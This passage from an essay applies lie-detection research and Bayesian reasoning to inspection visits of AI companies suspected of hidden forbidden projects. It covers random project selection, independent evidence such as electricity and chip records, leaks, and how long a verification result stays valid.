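Visitors may do little better than chance at telling whether their hosts are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents reporting studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and without special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

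On these figures, if the engineer believes what a company's head of safety tells her, the likelihood ratio is 53/61, or about 0.87, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 46%. If she thinks he is lying, her suspicion should rise from 50% to 55%. A favourable impression therefore lowers her suspicion about as much as a clean result from one project drawn by lot.

Some features of an official visit make it harder to judge whether a host is honest. Bond and DePaulo found that planned lies were harder to spot than unplanned ones, and a host with a month's notice has time to plan. They also found that people judged speakers to be more honest when talking with them than when only watching. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a nervous engineer at an honest company may make a bad impression.

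Sending professionals doesn't solve the problem. Bond and DePaulo found that experts, a category that included police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than other people in 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements. It isn't worth looking for someone with a gift for catching lies either. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later examined individual scores and found that the best, about 75%, were no higher than guessing could have produced.

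More recent work gives similar results. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record two short videos, one about a real news story and one about an invented one. Viewers paid for accuracy believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true ones. An honest host may likewise assume that its honesty is obvious and offer too little proof.

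All these experiments concern judgements of what people say and how they say it. They don't test a visitor's ability to check an answer against an invoice, or to notice contradictions like those about smallpox that exposed the staff at Vector. Bond and DePaulo also found that judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched and listened, whereas silent video was nearly useless. A colleague who stays at home and reads the transcripts, without having socialised with the hosts, may therefore be useful to the team.

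### One case from start to finish

The engineer's government is considering an agreement with the company that has 20 projects. She starts with a 50% suspicion that the company is hostile, or odds of 1 to 1. Her delegation picks five of the projects at random and finds nothing forbidden in them. The ratio of 0.55 lowers her suspicion to 36%.

Her government then gets a year of electricity records from the company's supplier and compares them with the work the company says it did. They match. She estimates that 90 in 100 benign companies would pass this check and 45 in 100 hostile ones, a ratio of 0.5. So

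1 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275

and odds of 0.275 to 1 are a suspicion of 22%. The chance that the company is benign is 78%.

If the government would lose as much by signing with a hostile company as it would gain by signing with a benign one, it needs to be at least 50% confident that the company is benign, so 78% is more than enough. If the loss would be nine times the gain, it needs 90% confidence, and the visit has not provided enough evidence. With $1 billion to gain and $9 billion to lose, signing at 78% confidence would cost the government about $1.2 billion on average.

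In that case she could look for more independent evidence with a ratio of 0.4 or lower, which would bring her to 90%. Or her government could negotiate an agreement with a smaller possible loss. At 78%, it can accept a possible loss of up to about 3.6 times the gain, so it could sign if a right to leave at a month's notice cut the loss from nine times the gain to three times.

Her conclusion depends heavily on where she started:

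| Suspicion at the start | After the clean visit | After the electricity records | Sign at equal stakes? | Sign if the loss is nine times the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 11% | Yes | No, but only just |
| 50% | 36% | 22% | Yes | No |
| 80% | 69% | 52% | No, but only just | No |

The colleague who began at 80% would therefore refuse to sign even at equal stakes.

The calculation also assumes that the visit and the electricity records are independent. If a hostile company could pass both checks with the same trick, such as moving its forbidden work to a rented site abroad, the records may add almost nothing, and suspicion would stay near 36%.

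Ignoring how the projects were selected would do more damage. Suppose the company chose the five projects and the engineer treated them as a random draw. She would again arrive at 22%, but the correct figure is 33% because the visit gave her no evidence. If the possible loss from signing were three times the possible gain, her government would need 75% confidence to sign. It would sign because it believed its confidence was 78%, although the correct figure was 67%.

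### Going back, and how long a result lasts

If the visitors make a new random selection from the company's list each time, and the list is complete, every clean visit is new evidence. But some hostile companies will leave their forbidden projects off the list and pass every visit. The table gives the suspicion after a run of clean visits if it starts at 50%.

| Clean visits | Complete list, visitors draw lots | Half of hostile companies omit their forbidden projects, visitors draw lots | Company picks |
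|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 34% | 50% |

In the third column the suspicion can never fall below 33%. After two or three visits on the same terms, the delegation would do better to check the list against budgets, staff numbers or chip purchases.

Visitors who return also get to know their hosts, which can both help and hinder their judgement. Bond and DePaulo found that judges with earlier exposure to a speaker were right about whether the speaker was lying 56% of the time, compared with 52% without it. But across the studies, people were also more inclined to believe speakers they had seen before, so it is sensible to include at least one newcomer on every visit.

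Results also go out of date, because the host's leaders or their aims may change (the type shift problem). If a benign company has a 5% chance of turning hostile each year, and no hostile company becomes benign, the engineer's 78% falls to 74% after one year. A government that needs 75% could rely on her report for less than a year, and one that needs 50% could do so for about eight years.

A steady 5% is crude because aims are more likely to change at particular moments. An agreement could require a new visit whenever the chief executive leaves, the state buys a large stake or the company pulls far ahead of its rivals.

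An unfavourable judgement also becomes less reliable with time. In one of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, each generation of leaders remembers only the other side's most recent move. One misread gesture can start a long conflict, but after enough time leaders realise they can learn little about their rivals from the conflict, and they try peace again. A government that refuses to deal with a company because of something the company did ten years ago under different owners should ask how much it can still infer from that conduct.

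### Sources the host does not control

The electricity records helped the engineer because the company had not chosen or prepared them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), a commentary that argues for slowing AI development, proposed several sources of this kind for finding hidden projects. The United States and China would make the leading chip producers hand over records of what they made and sold, and would compare the total with the computing power at declared sites. The two governments would also check satellite images and electricity use as a precaution.

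Whether a source is outside the host's control depends on who the host is. A company can't easily alter its electricity supplier's records, but a government may be able to, especially if it owns the supplier. A government may also be able to alter the sales records of a chipmaker based in its country. Sales records also miss smuggled chips.

The commentary's main proposal is to replace escorted visits with American and Chinese inspectors who would work inside the other country's leading AI companies and could read their messages, code and computing logs. It argues that this would give away few additional secrets, because rival states can already steal most of them. Many governments would dispute that, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. The logs would also come from the company's own monitoring systems, so a company that expected inspectors could keep sensitive work off those systems. Even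 so, a large company would find it much harder to falsify years of messages than to rehearse a tour.

People can also leak information. If each person who knows of a forbidden project has a 1% chance each year of telling an outsider, a project with 30 people has a 26% chance of leaking within a year, and one with 300 people has a 95% chance. A year without a leak should lower a 50% suspicion that the project exists to 43% if it would need 30 people, and to 5% if it would need 300. These figures assume that people decide independently, but threats can silence everyone at once, as they did at Theresienstadt. Staff also can't leak to outsiders they don't know how to reach.

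A leak can be very strong evidence. If 30% of hostile companies and 3% of benign ones would produce a detailed and credible leak in a given year, one such leak raises the probability that a company is hostile from 50% to 91%. But a former employee may hold a grudge, and a rival may invent a document. The engineer should therefore collect leaks and complaints before she travels so that she can check them during the visit, as Davis did with his map at Obolensk.

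### False reassurance and refusing contact

A false clearance can hurt people who had no part in the visit. The prisoners at Theresienstadt had more to lose from Rossel's report than the ICRC did. An AI company's customers, staff and neighbours may likewise rely on a headline about a successful inspection, so the delegation's right to publish the terms of the visit and list what the host withheld matters as much as anything on the itinerary. If the host insists on controlling the announcement, the delegation has a good reason to decline the visit.

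Otherwise the case for visiting is usually strong. The threshold formula also applies to the visit, but L is much smaller because a visit puts less at risk than an agreement does. A government that needs 90% confidence to sign an agreement may need only 10% or 20% to send six people for a week, if it gains something from the contact.

Refusing contact can also make a mistake permanent. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main model, two sides take turns to move first, and each sometimes misreads the other's restraint as aggression. Neither side knows when it has been misread, so a benign country that meets hostility can't tell whether its rival is hostile or is responding to a misreading. Both may then stop cooperating, which leaves neither with any evidence that would change its mind.

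Misreadings are still dangerous when they are rare, because their rarity makes each apparent insult more convincing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its host is hostile, and then sees what looks like a hostile act. If a benign host would give that impression by accident one time in ten, the government's estimate rises to 71%. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the estimate rises to 96%, although the host may still be benign.

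The model's players care only about the present round, so they never take a small loss to find out whether they were wrong. Real governments can, and a visit is one of the ways to find out with a smaller loss.

The trap also depends on secrecy, because two benign players in the model eventually learn to trust each other when both can see how each move was read. A delegation can therefore help by telling its host, before it leaves, what it will report and which events made it suspicious. Hecker did this in North Korea. A benign host can then explain the locked door, and a hostile host learns little that it couldn't have guessed, as long as the delegation doesn't reveal its sources.
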